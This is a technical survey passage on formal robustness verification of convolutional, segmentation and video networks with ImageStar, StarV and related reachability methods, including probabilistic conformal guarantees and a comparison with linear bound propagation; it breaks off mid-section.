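To apply a convolutional layer to an ImageStar, the verifier convolves the centre and adds the bias, then convolves each generator without adding the bias. Adding it to a generator as well would wrongly multiply the bias by $\alpha_i$. The constraints stay the same. Because a convolution is an affine map, the result is exact, as with an ordinary star.

In the example, Tran and colleagues use a filter with weights 1 and 1 in the top row, −1 and 0 in the bottom row, and a bias of −1. The filter moves two pixels at a time, so its windows do not overlap. In the top left window, the centre gives $0+4-2+0-1=1$ and the generator gives 1, so the output pixel is $1+\alpha$, which ranges from −1 to 3. The other three output pixels are constant because their windows do not contain the disturbed pixel.

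Average pooling works the same way. Over the window, the centre image averages $(0+4+2+3)/4=2.25$ and the generator averages 0.25, so the pooled pixel is $2.25+0.25\alpha$.

Many convolutional networks also contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale each channel. Once training has finished, such a layer subtracts a fixed mean $\mu$, divides by a fixed standard deviation $\sigma$, multiplies by a learned factor $\gamma$ and adds a learned offset $\eta$. The centre and generators become

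$$c'=\frac{\gamma}{\sigma}(c-\mu)+\eta,\qquad v_i'=\frac{\gamma}{\sigma}\,v_i .$$

With $\mu=2$, $\sigma=\gamma=1$ and $\eta=0$, the convolved pixel $1+\alpha$ becomes $-1+\alpha$.

A fully connected layer combines all pixels at once, so the verifier flattens the centre and each generator into a column vector and multiplies it by the weight matrix. After that, the set is an ordinary star.

VeriVITAL's *ImageStar & VolumeStar* explains that the images are not flattened earlier because keeping their shape saves computation in the convolutional layers. For the ImageNet layer with 64 filters described earlier, convolving one image takes about 87 million multiplications, while multiplying by the full matrix would take about 480 billion, some 5,600 times as many. The verifier can also reuse fast convolution code written for ordinary images, as NNV did in 2020 with the MatConvNet library. But it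 has to run the convolution once for the centre and once for every generator, so the amount of computation grows with the number of variables in the input set.

### Max pooling

Max pooling is harder because the position of the largest pixel in a window may depend on $\alpha$. Suppose we apply 2 × 2 max pooling to the original image in the example. In the top left window, the pixels 2 and 0 are always smaller than the pixel 3, so the maximum is either 3 or $4+\alpha$. It is $4+\alpha$ if $\alpha\ge-1$ and 3 if $\alpha\le-1$.

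Exact analysis splits the ImageStar into one piece per candidate:

- for $-1\le\alpha\le2$, the pooled pixel is $4+\alpha$;
- for $-2\le\alpha\le-1$, the pooled pixel is 3.

A window with $q$ candidates splits one ImageStar into $q$. Each copy gets the constraints that its candidate is at least as large as the others, and takes the new pixel's centre and generator values from that candidate. The algorithm first fills in every window that has only one candidate, then processes the remaining windows one at a time.

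Most of the computation goes into finding the candidates. An array of 224 × 224 × 32 values has about 1.6 million entries, and computing the exact range of each requires solving two linear programs. Tran and colleagues estimate that this would take about ten hours at 0.01 seconds per program. Their algorithm therefore uses the fast range estimate to rule out most pixels and solves linear programs only for the rest.

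The approximate method avoids the split by introducing a new predicate variable $\beta$ for the unknown maximum, with the constraints

$$\beta\ge4+\alpha,\qquad \beta\ge3,\qquad \beta\le6 .$$

The upper limit is the largest value that any pixel in the window can take. This rule works unchanged for any number of candidates, but it is much looser than the triangle relaxation used for ReLU. At $\alpha=-2$ the true maximum is 3, but the rule allows $\beta$ to be as large as 6. Since $\max(4+\alpha,3)=3+\mathrm{ReLU}(1+\alpha)$, a triangle would give the sloping limit $\beta\le4.5+0.75\alpha$, which equals 3 at $\alpha=-2$ and 6 at $\alpha=2$. The region allowed by the constant limit has five times the area of the triangle.

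A later layer can subtract $\alpha$ from the pooled pixel if another channel has kept the value of the disturbed pixel. The exact result then lies between 4 and 5. The triangle also gives [4, 5], but the constant limit gives [4, 8]. If results of 6 or more are unsafe, the approximate method returns "unknown", although the triangle would be tight enough to prove safety.

### ReLU and the number of sets

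ReLU acts on each pixel of an ImageStar as it does on each neuron of a star. The normalised pixel $-1+\alpha$ from above, which Tran and colleagues also use as their ReLU example, runs from −3 to 1. Exact analysis splits the set at $\alpha=1$, while the triangle relaxation replaces the pixel by a new variable with

$$\beta\ge0,\qquad \beta\ge-1+\alpha,\qquad \beta\le0.5+0.25\alpha .$$

The table gives the worst cases for one incoming ImageStar.

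| Layer | Exact analysis | Approximate analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution, average pooling, batch normalisation, fully connected | 1 set | 1 set, nothing added |
| Max pooling with $n$ windows of $k$ pixels | $k^n$ sets | 1 set, $n$ new variables, $n(k+1)$ new constraints |
| ReLU on $N$ pixels | $2^N$ sets | 1 set, $N$ new variables, $3N$ new constraints |

For the 4 × 4 image, max pooling could produce up to $4^4=256$ sets but produces only two. A pooling layer that reduces 224 × 224 × 64 values to 112 × 112 × 64 has 802,816 windows, so the number of sets it could produce in the worst case has more than 480,000 digits.

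Only input sets with many independent variables come near these numbers. With a single predicate variable, the set is a line segment, and the input of each ReLU in a layer changes linearly along it. Each input can then cross zero at most once, so a layer of $N$ ReLUs cuts the segment into at most $N+1$ pieces instead of $2^N$. Later layers can cut the pieces again, but the number of pieces grows far more slowly than the general bound. The exact analysis of very large networks in 2020 depended on this special case.

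### The MNIST experiments of 2020

Tran and colleagues trained a small, a medium and a large convolutional network on MNIST digits, with accuracies of 98%, 99.7% and 99.9%. They applied a so-called brightening attack, which in this version darkens pixels, to 100 correctly classified images. Every pixel with a value of at least $d$, on a scale from 0 to 255, can change to any value between 0 and $\delta$ times its original value. At $d=240$ the attack affects 25 pixels per image on average. With $\delta=0.015$, each of them can take any value from 0 to just under 4.

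The input set contains images in which the brightest pixels are already almost black and can vary only slightly in how black they are. The original image is not in the set. A proof therefore covers a small box around a heavily altered digit and does not cover intermediate shades of grey.

The comparison again used NNV's own versions of the zonotope method and DeepPoly. The zonotope method proved no case on any of the three networks. These are the results of the other two methods for $d=240$:

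| Network | $\delta$ | Proved, DeepPoly | Proved, ImageStar | Seconds, DeepPoly | Seconds, ImageStar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.005 | 72% | 73% | 18 | 26 |
| Small | 0.015 | 65% | 71% | 54 | 119 |
| Medium | 0.005 | 69% | 90% | 302 | 103 |
| Medium | 0.015 | 38% | 88% | 3,148 | 2,462 |
| Large | 0.005 | 81% | 99% | 1,872 | 123 |
| Large | 0.015 | out of memory | 99% | – | 1,523 |

When $\delta$ was tripled on the medium network, DeepPoly lost nearly half of its proofs and the ImageStar method lost two. The ImageStar bounds evidently loosened much less over the depth of the network. The remaining 10 to 12% of images may include some that the network actually misclassifies once the bright pixels are black, so they are not necessarily failures of the method.

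The zonotope result is harder to interpret. On one image of the digit 0, NNV's zonotope method took 93 seconds, compared with 0.74 for the ImageStar and 0.3 for DeepPoly. Tran and colleagues attribute both the slowness and the loose bounds to the many new variables the method introduces. But speed is normally the main advantage of zonotopes, and the gap nearly disappears when the same study tests against DeepZ, the original zonotope tool.

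That test used a network with four convolutional and two max-pooling layers, trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes. The network classified only 48 of the 100 test images correctly, and the attack brightened pixels that were already within $\delta$ of full brightness. At $\delta=0.005$ both tools proved all 48 cases. At $\delta=0.015$ DeepZ proved 44 in 129 seconds, while the ImageStar method proved 46 in 468 seconds, more than three times as long. The two tests used different networks and attacks, so their results do not contradict each other, but the second is the fairer comparison of the tools.

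### VGG16 and VGG19

Tran and colleagues also tested much larger networks, VGG16 and its deeper relative VGG19. They started from photographs of bell peppers and used DeepFool, a standard attack, to compute an adversarial version of each. With $x_0$ for the photograph and $x_{\text{adv}}$ for its adversarial version, the input set is

$$\big\{\,x_0+(l+\alpha)\,(x_{\text{adv}}-x_0)\;:\;0\le\alpha\le\alpha_{\max}\,\big\}.$$

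The number $l$, for example 0.98, determines how far the set lies along the line from the photograph to the attack image. The set has one predicate variable and one generator, which is the difference between the two images. The limit $\alpha_{\max}$ was $10^{-7}$ or $2\times10^{-7}$.

So the input set is a line segment whose length is one or two ten-millionths of the distance between the two images. If the attack changes a pixel by 10 levels out of 255, that pixel varies by one or two millionths of a level across the whole set. Neighbouring single-precision numbers near 100 are about eight millionths apart, so in single precision the two ends of the segment might round to the same value at that pixel. A proof for such a set shows very little more than running the network once at $l$.

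On 20 photographs, with $l$ between 0.96 and 0.98, the ImageStar method proved 17 cases for VGG16 and 19 or 20 for VGG19. DeepPoly proved the same numbers. Sets this small require almost no approximation, so ImageStar did not have the precision advantage it had in the MNIST tests.

Tran and colleagues then compared exact and approximate analysis on a single bell pepper image. For VGG16 both methods proved every case in 59 to 68 seconds. VGG19 was more varied, as these results for $\alpha_{\max}=2\times10^{-7}$ show:

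| Position $l$ | Exact answer | Seconds | Approximate answer | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | proved | 1,770 | proved | 197 |
| 80% | proved | 175 | proved | 201 |
| 95% | proved | 146 | proved | 122 |
| 97% | proved | 122 | proved | 107 |
| 98% | counterexample | 205 | unknown | 107 |
| 98.999% | counterexample | 107 | unknown | 101 |

At 98% of the attack, exact analysis produced an image that VGG19 classifies as a strawberry, while the approximate method returned only "unknown". Because the segment is so short, testing a few images from it would probably have found the error too.

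Exact analysis is sensitive to the size of the set. The case in the first row took only 234 seconds with $\alpha_{\max}=10^{-7}$, so doubling the length of the segment multiplied the time by more than seven.

### Why the size of the input set matters most

On VGG19, the verifier spent nearly all of its computing time on the five max-pooling layers and 18 ReLU layers, where it solves LPs to find ranges and compare candidates. The convolutional and fully connected layers hold most of the network's parameters but took little time, which explains why verifying a network with more than 100 million parameters could be feasible. The number of LPs depends on how many pixels have an uncertain sign or an uncertain maximum, and that number grows with the input set.

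Tran and colleagues hypothesized from their results that all existing methods able to handle large networks, including their own, can do so only for small input sets. A larger set increases computing time, memory use and looseness.

The approximate method avoids the growing number of sets but can still run out of memory. Each unstable pixel adds a generator, which is a full image with as many channels as the layer. If 100 pixels are unstable in the first ReLU layer of VGG19, the next layer receives 100 generators of 224 × 224 × 64 values each, which take about 2.4 GB in double precision. If all 150,528 input values could change independently, the generators would take about 180 GB for the input set and about 3.9 TB after the first convolution.

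The VGG results have since been superseded. In *StarV*, Tran, Choi and colleagues describe a successor to ImageStars that stores the generators as sparse matrices and handles attacks on up to 3,000 pixels of a VGG16 input.

### An exact alternative with vertices and faces

Exact analysis can avoid LPs by storing the vertices of each set. In *Reachability Analysis of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Yang, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2021) represent a set by the coordinates of its vertices and by its face lattice, which lists all its faces and records which ones contain which others. A tetrahedron, for example, has 15 faces in this sense: four vertices, six edges, four triangles and the solid itself.

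A convolution or any other affine layer moves the vertices and leaves the lattice unchanged. To find out whether a ReLU splits the set, the algorithm checks the sign of the neuron's input at every vertex. If all signs agree, no split is necessary. If they differ, the algorithm

1. finds the edges that run from a positive to a negative vertex, and then all the larger faces that contain these edges;
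2. creates a new face where the cut meets each of them, beginning with a new vertex on each edge;
3. separates the old faces into a positive and a negative part;
4. attaches the new faces to both parts.

For ReLU, the negative part then gets the value 0 for that neuron.

In the 4 × 4 example, the input set is a segment with vertices at $\alpha=-2$ and $\alpha=2$. For max pooling, the algorithm compares the two largest pixels. Their difference, $(4+\alpha)-3$, is −1 at the first vertex and 3 at the second, so the cut passes between them. Interpolation puts the new vertex at $\alpha=-1$, the same point that the ImageStar method finds with constraints. A full 2 × 2 window needs up to six pairwise comparisons. Yang and colleagues give a worst case of $2^{3n}$ sets for $n$ windows, which is higher than the $4^n$ for ImageStars because successive cuts can divide the region where one pixel is largest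 into several pieces. For $n$ ReLUs, the worst case is $2^n$ sets, as before.

The algorithm also records which input point each vertex came from, so it can trace an unsafe output set back to the inputs that cause it. Its weakness is that the number of vertices grows exponentially, since a box with $n$ free values has $2^n$ corners. A colour pixel has three free values, so a box over one pixel has eight corners and a box over ten pixels has about a billion. An ImageStar describes the same ten-pixel set with 30 generators.

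Yang and colleagues therefore tested changes to one sensitive pixel. They used 100 CIFAR-10 images, let each colour value of the pixel change by at most $\epsilon$, and allowed one hour per image.

| Method | Proved, $\epsilon=0.01$ | Violated | Total seconds | Proved, $\epsilon=0.05$ | Violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate ImageStar | 66 | 0 | 2,303 | 0 | 0 |
| Exact ImageStar | 77 | 22 | 27,335 | 3 | 5 |
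| DeepZ | 76 | 0 | 1,552 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepPoly | 75 | 0 | 76,019 | 5 | 0 |
| Face lattice | 78 | 22 | 5,241 | 35 | 65 |

The face lattice decided every case at both radii and was about five times faster than exact ImageStars at the smaller radius. At $\epsilon=0.05$ the exact ImageStar method used up its 128 GB of memory. At $\epsilon=0.15$ the face lattice still decided 92 of the 100 cases.

The table also shows DeepZ proving more cases than the approximate ImageStar method, the reverse of their ranking in the MNIST tests. At $\epsilon=0.01$, DeepZ proved 76 of the 78 robust cases and the approximate ImageStar method proved 66. ReLU layers alone are unlikely to explain this, because the triangle lies inside the zonotope's parallelogram. The constant upper limit for max pooling could explain it if the network has max-pooling layers. Approximate ImageStars are therefore not more precise than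 zonotopes for every network and tool.

Perturbing even one pixel can produce millions of exact sets. On one CIFAR-10 image, a radius of 0.02 gave 42,931 output sets in 49 seconds, and a radius of 0.10 gave 2.7 million in 49 minutes. For such cases, Yang and colleagues offer a faster version that ranks neurons by their influence on the output and splits fully only at a chosen share of them. At the remaining neurons that would cause a split, it keeps one half of the set and discards the other. With a share of 1%, the computation for radius 0.10 took five seconds and produced 143 sets.

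This version computes only part of the reachable set, so it can find counterexamples but cannot prove robustness. It is the only version that Yang and colleagues ran on VGG16. They used it as an attack on 200 images, changing one pixel after another until the network misclassified the image. Each pixel took about 25 seconds.

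## Reducing memory, and extending image sets to segmentation and video

An ImageStar is compact only while it has few generators. After the first convolution of VGG16, each generator holds 224 × 224 × 64 values, which take up about 26 MB in double precision. Two hundred generators take up about 5 GB and 3,000 about 77 GB, not counting those that unstable ReLUs add later. Tran and colleagues did not have this problem on VGG16 in 2020 because their input sets had a single generator.

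Nearly all of these values are zero. If a generator changes one colour value of the photograph, a 3 × 3 filter covers that value at no more than nine positions. The layer has 64 filters, so the convolved generator has at most 576 nonzero values out of 3.2 million.

### Sparse generators in StarV

StarV, the Python tool that Tran and colleagues presented in 2025, stores only the nonzero values. Its SparseImageStar flattens each generator into a column and joins the columns into one sparse matrix. The coordinate format (COO) records the row, column and value of every nonzero entry. The compressed sparse row format (CSR) lists the entries row by row and records where each row starts, so it does not repeat the row number for every entry. With 8-byte values and 4-byte indices, the 3,000 generators take about 28 MB in COO instead of 77 GB.

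Flattening an image hides which values are neighbours, which a convolution depends on. StarV recovers the positions by index shifting, which calculates where each nonzero entry moves without rebuilding the image. In the 4 × 4 grey image from the ImageStar example, the disturbed pixel is the second in the first row, so the flattened generator has a single 1 at index 2 of 16. Since each row has four pixels, index 2 means row 1, column 2. The 2 × 2 filter moves two pixels at a time, so this pixel lies in the top right corner of the first window, where the filter weight is 1. The convolved generator therefore has a single 1 at index 1 of 4, which agrees with the pixel $1+\alpha$ found earlier.

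StarV does all these multiplications for a layer as a product of two sparse matrices. Average pooling is the same operation with equal weights.

The format saves the most memory in the early layers, where the images are largest. The generators become less sparse with depth because every convolution spreads a change over a wider area, and in the last convolutional layers of VGG16, one input value can affect most positions. But each of those layers has only 14 × 14 × 512 values, or 0.8 MB per generator, so even 3,000 generators with no zeros would fit into 2.4 GB.

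### The VGG16 test

Tran and colleagues tested StarV on a photograph of corn from the 2023 verification competition. They let between 200 and 3,000 randomly chosen pixels each change by at most 0.001/255. Every tool had 12 hours per problem on a computer with 126 GB of memory. The table gives the times in seconds.

| Attacked pixels | StarV, CSR | StarV, COO | nnenum, converted network | β-CROWN, converted network |
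|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 643 | 871 | 744 | 26,782 |
| 400 | 1,089 | 1,543 | 1,355 | timeout |
| 1,000 | 2,512 | 4,077 | timeout | timeout |
| 3,000 | 7,709 | 17,362 | out of memory | timeout |

Dense ImageStars ran out of memory in all four cases, in both StarV and NNV, and so did DeepPoly. Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, timed out in all four, as did α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bound propagation with branch and bound.

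nnenum and the two CROWN variants did not run on the original VGG16. They received a "relufied" version in which ReLUs replace max pooling. If the conversion builds the maximum of each 2 × 2 window from three pairwise comparisons, it adds about 4.6 million ReLUs to the 13.6 million already there. StarV's lead over nnenum, a factor of 1.15 to 1.24 on the two smaller problems, is too small to say much about the algorithms when the networks differ. The two larger problems are stronger evidence, although the conversion may have contributed to nnenum's failures there too. The dense ImageStars failed on both versions of the network, so for them the cause was the storage format.

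The input sets are still small. With 200 attacked pixels, the output set has 358 predicate variables. Three free colour values per pixel would need at least 600, so an attacked "pixel" is apparently a single colour value. If so, the largest test leaves 98% of the 150,528 input values fixed. The radius is a thousandth of one brightness level, so an ordinary image file, which stores only whole levels, could not record any of the changes in the set. VGG16 is also almost linear at this radius. With 3,000 attacked values, the output set has 4,871 variables, so all the ReLU and max-pooling layers together added fewer than 2,000. The test shows that StarV can store the sets, but it gives little evidence of how tight they would be at a radius that matters in practice.

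Tran and colleagues also report that the sparse format uses 18 times less memory, but their peak figures, 38.91 MB compared with 0.59 GB, give a factor of about 15. Both figures are for an attack on only 20 pixels, and the factor should grow with the number of pixels. The centre image is not sparse and takes about 26 MB after the first convolution in either format (again in double precision), so most of the 38.91 MB does not depend on how many pixels are attacked.

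On small networks the sparse format can be slower than the dense one. Tran and colleagues repeated the brightening attack from 2020 on the three MNIST networks. With a brightness threshold of 250 and $\delta=0.005$, the large network took 0.19 seconds with StarV's dense ImageStars, 0.53 with CSR and 0.55 with NNV. The advantage over NNV is clearer on larger input sets. For the medium network with a threshold of 240 and $\delta=0.015$, CSR took 0.64 seconds, dense ImageStars 0.86 and NNV 5.40. All three proved the same 88 cases. StarV's dense version is also fast because it uses index shifting.

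### Segmentation: a label for every pixel

An image classifier gives an image one label, but a semantic segmentation network labels every pixel, for example as road, car or pedestrian. In an example from VeriVITAL's *Semantic Segmentation*, a network with 11 classes outputs 180,224 scores for an image of 128 × 128 pixels.

These networks usually shrink the image to detect larger structures and then enlarge it again. *Robustness Verification of Semantic Segmentation Neural Networks Using Relaxed Reachability* extended star reachability to the layers they use in 2021. A transposed convolution enlarges the image by multiplying a whole filter by each pixel and writing the result into a block of the output. With the filter rows (1, 2) and (0, −1), the uncertain pixel $1+\alpha$ becomes

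$$\begin{pmatrix}1+\alpha & 2+2\alpha\\ 0 & -1-\alpha\end{pmatrix}.$$

The layer adds blocks where they overlap. A dilated convolution leaves gaps between the filter weights, so the nine weights of a 3 × 3 filter with a dilation factor of 2 span 5 × 5 pixels. Both layers are affine, so the set stays exact.

Finally, the verifier decides whether each pixel is robust. A simple method computes the range of each class score. The pixel is robust if the lower limit of the original class is above the upper limits of all other classes, non-robust if another class meets this condition, and unknown otherwise. Computing the ranges separately can cause a robust pixel to be labelled unknown. Suppose the original class has score $2+\alpha$ and the only other class has score $1+\alpha$, with $\alpha$ between −1 and 1. Their ranges, [1, 3] and [0, 2], overlap, although the first score is always larger by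 1. Using a linear program to bound the difference between the two scores would prove the pixel robust.

Solving this many linear programs is slow. Images in the M2NIST dataset have 64 × 84 pixels and contain up to three handwritten digits. There are 11 classes including the background, and each pixel has a score for each class, which makes 59,136 scores per image. With two linear programs per score and 0.01 seconds per program, the time Tran and colleagues assumed in 2020, one image would take about 20 minutes. A street scene of 720 × 960 pixels with 12 classes would take about 46 hours.

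*Benchmark*, by Pal, Lee and Johnson, defines measures for a whole image and proposes three MNIST and five M2NIST networks for testing them. The robustness value is the percentage of pixels that the verifier proves robust. Robustness sensitivity is the number of pixels not proved robust divided by the number of attacked pixels. For example, if an attack on 50 pixels of an M2NIST image leaves 5,268 of the 5,376 output pixels provably robust, the robustness value is 98.0% and the sensitivity is 108/50, or about 2.2. Robust intersection-over-union is the overlap between the verified and correct labels for each class, averaged over the classes.

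The robustness value can be high despite a serious failure. If a pedestrian fills 1% of the image, the value can be 99% even if the network misses the pedestrian entirely. The unknown pixels include both false alarms and pixels whose label does change for some inputs in the set.

In the 2021 experiments, networks with average pooling, transposed convolution and few ReLU layers were accurate and easier to verify. This fits the layer rules, since only the ReLU layers in such networks need approximation. The relaxation factor saved the most time on networks where ReLU layers took up most of the analysis time.

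### Video and three-dimensional scans

A VolumeStar is a star set whose centre and generators are four-dimensional arrays, with dimensions for height, width, channels and frames. For a medical scan, the fourth dimension is depth instead of time. A three-dimensional convolution also slides its filter along this dimension, but the layer remains affine. VeriVITAL lists three-dimensional convolution and average pooling among the supported layers. The method appeared as VideoStar in *Robustness Verification of Video Classification Neural Networks* (2025) and is now part of NNV 3.0.

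Tumlin and colleagues tested the method on a network that classifies four-frame videos of MNIST digits. Every pixel in every frame could change by up to 1, 2 or 3 brightness levels out of 255. At each of these three limits, the method proved 7 of 10 videos robust, taking 36 to 38 seconds on average, and returned "unknown" for the other three. With only ten videos, this result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 35% and 93%.

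Four frames is also much shorter than the usual video input. C3D, one of the video networks for which VeriVITAL recommends VolumeStars, reads 16 colour frames of 112 × 112 pixels. If all 602,112 input values could change independently, the generators would need about 62 TB of memory after the first convolution. Tumlin and colleagues name the number and size of frames as the method's limits.

One way around this is to allow fewer independent changes. Varghese, Wicker and Lomuscio (2026), in *Hybrid Robustness Verification for Spatio-Temporal Neural Networks*, argue that independent noise in every frame is an unrealistic attack. For example, a sticker on a car bumper appears in many consecutive frames. They therefore require a disturbance to have the same values in all the frames it affects. A patch of 10 × 10 colour pixels over 16 frames then has 300 free values instead of 4,800.

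Sharing can also tighten the bounds. Suppose a filter detects motion by subtracting a pixel in one frame from the same pixel in the next, and each may change by up to $\epsilon$. Independent changes can move the result by up to $2\epsilon$, but a shared change cancels out. Varghese and colleagues compute the bounds of the first convolution exactly under such constraints, then switch to bounds that take less computation. These are either interval bounds or Lipschitz bounds, which limit how much a layer can magnify a change. On action recognition and driving videos, they certified up to 1.7 times as many inputs as with interval bounds throughout.

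They reject zonotopes because a video needs one generator per input value from the start. That objection is much weaker when changes are shared across frames. A VolumeStar could represent the patch with 300 generators, each a pattern across all 16 frames, and would track the sharing beyond the first layer. It would still need a new generator for every unstable ReLU.

*Scalable Neural Network Geometric Robustness Validation via Hölder Optimisation* scales to large video networks by considering only geometric changes, such as rotations, which have few parameters. The evidence for its correctness is partly empirical, because the method uses heuristics in its global search. The method gave no wrong results in tests on a large set of benchmarks.

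*Quantifying Robustness of Medical Image Segmentation Networks Using TensorStars* (Stuart and Duggirala, 2025) develops a similar star set for medical scans and applies it to the U-Net, a common network for marking organs. A U-Net first shrinks a scan and then enlarges it. Skip connections copy early results to later layers, where the network joins them to the enlarged scan. Both parts depend on the same input, so giving them separate predicate variables would make the set too large, as with Minkowski sums.

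Stuart and Duggirala measure fragility, which they define as the number of voxels (three-dimensional pixels) whose label can change divided by the number of voxels in the organ. Unlike the robustness value, this measure does not improve when the scan contains more background. On a network that marks kidneys, changes to fewer than 3% of the input voxels could alter up to 20% of the segmentation. An over-approximation gives only an upper limit on fragility, so they also compute a lower limit. Running the convolutions on a graphics card and the ReLU step on 32 processor cores made the analysis ten times faster.

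### What else NNV 3.0 adds

The release that Tumlin and colleagues described in September 2026 also covers graph neural networks, fairness properties and recurrent networks on sequences of varying length. ModelStar, another new set type, handles weights that are uncertain because a device rounds them to fewer bits. For a fixed input, the output of an affine layer is linear in its weights, so an uncertain weight can have its own generator and the set after that layer is exact. If several layers have uncertain weights, the method over-approximates.

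Tumlin and colleagues tested ModelStar on a fully connected MNIST network with five hidden layers. They let the weights of the fourth fully connected layer vary by 0.2% of their range, the rounding error from storing them in 8 bits. ModelStar proved that the network's label stayed the same for 69 of 100 images, compared with 13 for an earlier method based on interval bounds.

NNV 3.0's results on ordinary convolutional networks depend heavily on the benchmark. It proved a small residual network robust on all 25 MNIST images tested at radii up to 8/255, although the time rose from 6 seconds at 1/255 to 35 seconds at 8/255. On 30 problems from OVAL21, a benchmark from the 2021 competition, it proved none, found 10 counterexamples, returned "unknown" for 14 and ran out of time on 6.

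### Reachable sets from samples

According to VeriVITAL, both NNV's star method and α,β-CROWN ran out of memory on segmentation networks with 5 to 66 million parameters. For such networks NNV 3.0 offers a reachable set built from samples. It relies on conformal inference, a statistical method that uses past draws from an unknown distribution to bound the next one. VeriVITAL's *Probabilistic Verification Theory* describes the basic version:

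1. Choose a probability distribution over the input set, draw some inputs from it and run the network. The average output is the centre $c$, and the spread of the outputs gives a scale $\tau_k$ for each output value $k$.
2. Draw $m$ further inputs, the calibration set, and give each output $y_i$ the score $R_i=\max_k |y_i(k)-c(k)|/\tau_k$.
3. Sort the scores and take the $\ell$-th smallest, $R_\ell$.
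4. Return the box that extends from $c$ by $\tau_k R_\ell$ in each direction $k$.

Because the score is a maximum over all output values, a single calibration covers every pixel at once. Certifying each pixel separately would require adding up their error probabilities.

A box describes a set with thousands of dimensions poorly. Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues therefore train a small ReLU network to imitate the large one (*Scaling Data-Driven Probabilistic Robustness Analysis for Semantic Segmentation Neural Networks*). NNV computes a star that contains all outputs of the small network, and conformal inference bounds the difference between the two networks by a box. The Minkowski sum of the star and the box is the reachable set of the large network. If the small network imitates the large one well, the differences are much smaller than the outputs, so the box is small.

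This fails when many pixels can change, because the small network becomes hard to train and NNV runs out of memory on it. Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space*, replace the small network with a "clipping block". They collect sample outputs, typically 4,000, compress them to a few main directions of variation, and form their convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains them all. For every further output, a linear program finds the nearest point of the hull. Calibration bounds the distance to that point with an error box, and the reachable set is the hull enlarged by this box.

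They ran the method on 200 test images, with some attacks that could change the entire image.

| Dataset | Parameters | Scores per image | Calibration inputs | Coverage | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung X-rays | 14.8 million | 512 × 512 × 1 | 8,000 | 99.9% | 5.6 |
| Retinal scans (OCTA-500) | 5.5 million | 304 × 304 × 1 | 8,000 | 99.9% | 9.8 |
| Street scenes (CamVid) | 12.5 million | 720 × 960 × 12 | 8,000 | 99.9% | 18.3 |
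| Street scenes (Cityscapes) | 65.9 million | 256 × 512 × 19 | 921 | 99% | 3.5 |

The Cityscapes row uses the basic box. The analysis time depends mainly on how long the network takes to run on the samples. The largest network used the fewest samples, so it was the fastest to analyse, but it also had the lowest coverage.

On Cityscapes, VeriVITAL reports that fewer than 0.08% of pixels were undecided, compared with 5 to 39% for two methods based on randomised smoothing. Smoothing adds random noise to the input and takes a vote over the resulting labels. Its guarantee covers every input within the radius but applies to the noisy version of the network, whereas VeriVITAL's conformal guarantee applies to the original network but only for inputs drawn at random. Part of the difference in undecided pixels is therefore due to VeriVITAL's weaker claim about the inputs.

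### What coverage and confidence promise

Tumlin and colleagues used the sampling method on TinyYOLO, an object detector, with 9,230 calibration inputs per property. The method guaranteed coverage and confidence of at least 99.9% each. Coverage is the probability that a new input from the same distribution produces an output inside the returned set. Confidence is the probability, over the draw of the calibration set, that the returned set has at least the guaranteed coverage.

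The confidence follows from a short calculation. For 8,000 calibration inputs and $\ell=7{,}999$, the method uses the second-largest score. Consider the most extreme 0.1% of the score distribution. The set falls short of 99.9% coverage only if at most one calibration score lies in this extreme part, although eight would be expected there. The probability of that is

$$0.999^{8000}+8000\cdot0.001\cdot0.999^{7999}\approx0.003,$$

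so the confidence is 99.7%. This holds for any network and any distribution, provided that the samples are independent and the new input comes from the same distribution.

A proof of robustness covers every input, including those an attacker would choose. The conformal set may omit the outputs of up to 0.1% of inputs, and these may be the dangerous ones. When many input values can vary, the omitted outputs can lie far outside the set. Suppose 3,000 values vary independently and uniformly between −1 and 1, and the output is their sum. The exact range is −3,000 to 3,000, which a star gives immediately. Random sums have a standard deviation of about 32, so the second-largest deviation among 8,000 samples is typically around 116. If outputs above 1,000 are unsafe, the sampling method reports the property as satisfied, but an attacker can violate it by setting every value to 1.

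Rare violations also occur in trained networks. StarV can calculate the probability of a violation for ReLU networks by attaching a truncated normal distribution to a star set. For one aircraft collision-avoidance network and property, it gave about 9 in a million, while a simulation with ten million samples gave 0.4 in a million. The gap is larger than chance would explain, but both figures are far below 0.1%. Even at the higher figure, 8,000 random inputs would contain no violation about 93% of the time, whereas nnenum found a counterexample in 1.6 seconds.

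On TinyYOLO, the sampling method tried three of the benchmark's 72 properties and returned "unsat" for each after about two minutes. A sound verifier also returns "unsat" for a proved property, but as Tumlin and colleagues point out, a result is merely probabilistic if any step of the analysis used a sampled set.

The confidence level describes how often the procedure succeeds over repeated calibrations. It is not the probability that a particular favourable verdict is right. If a network violates a property on more than 0.1% of inputs, every favourable verdict about it is wrong, however rarely the procedure gives one. *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals* (Coppola and Mazo, 2025) shows that several studies of control systems made a related mistake. They scored each sample only as safe or unsafe and read the conformal guarantee as an estimate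 of the failure probability. With only two outcomes, the method can reach its promised coverage by sometimes returning the set that contains both, which is useless.

Coppola and Mazo recommend estimating the failure probability of a single property with the classical method of counting failures and calculating a binomial confidence interval. If none of 9,230 random inputs violates the property, this method bounds the failure probability at about 0.075% with 99.9% confidence. That bound is slightly tighter than the 0.1% from the conformal set, and it doesn't require computing a reachable set. A reachable set is more useful when a user wants to check many properties after one calibration, or to pass the set to another component of a larger system.

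## Linear bound propagation as the alternative to set propagation

Star methods push a whole set forward from the input, while linear bound propagation works backward from one number that the network computes, such as the difference between two class scores. It rewrites that number layer by layer until only the inputs remain. The result is a linear function, so a simple formula gives its minimum and maximum over a box without solving an LP.

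Two versions of linear bound propagation appeared within months of each other. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN. *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) introduced DeepPoly, which the NNV developers reimplemented for their comparisons with star sets. Both also handle smooth activation functions such as tanh, but the ReLU case shows how they work.

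### Two lines for every neuron

Let $h=\mathrm{ReLU}(y)$ be an unstable neuron whose input $y$ lies between $l<0$ and $u>0$. The method encloses it between two lines:

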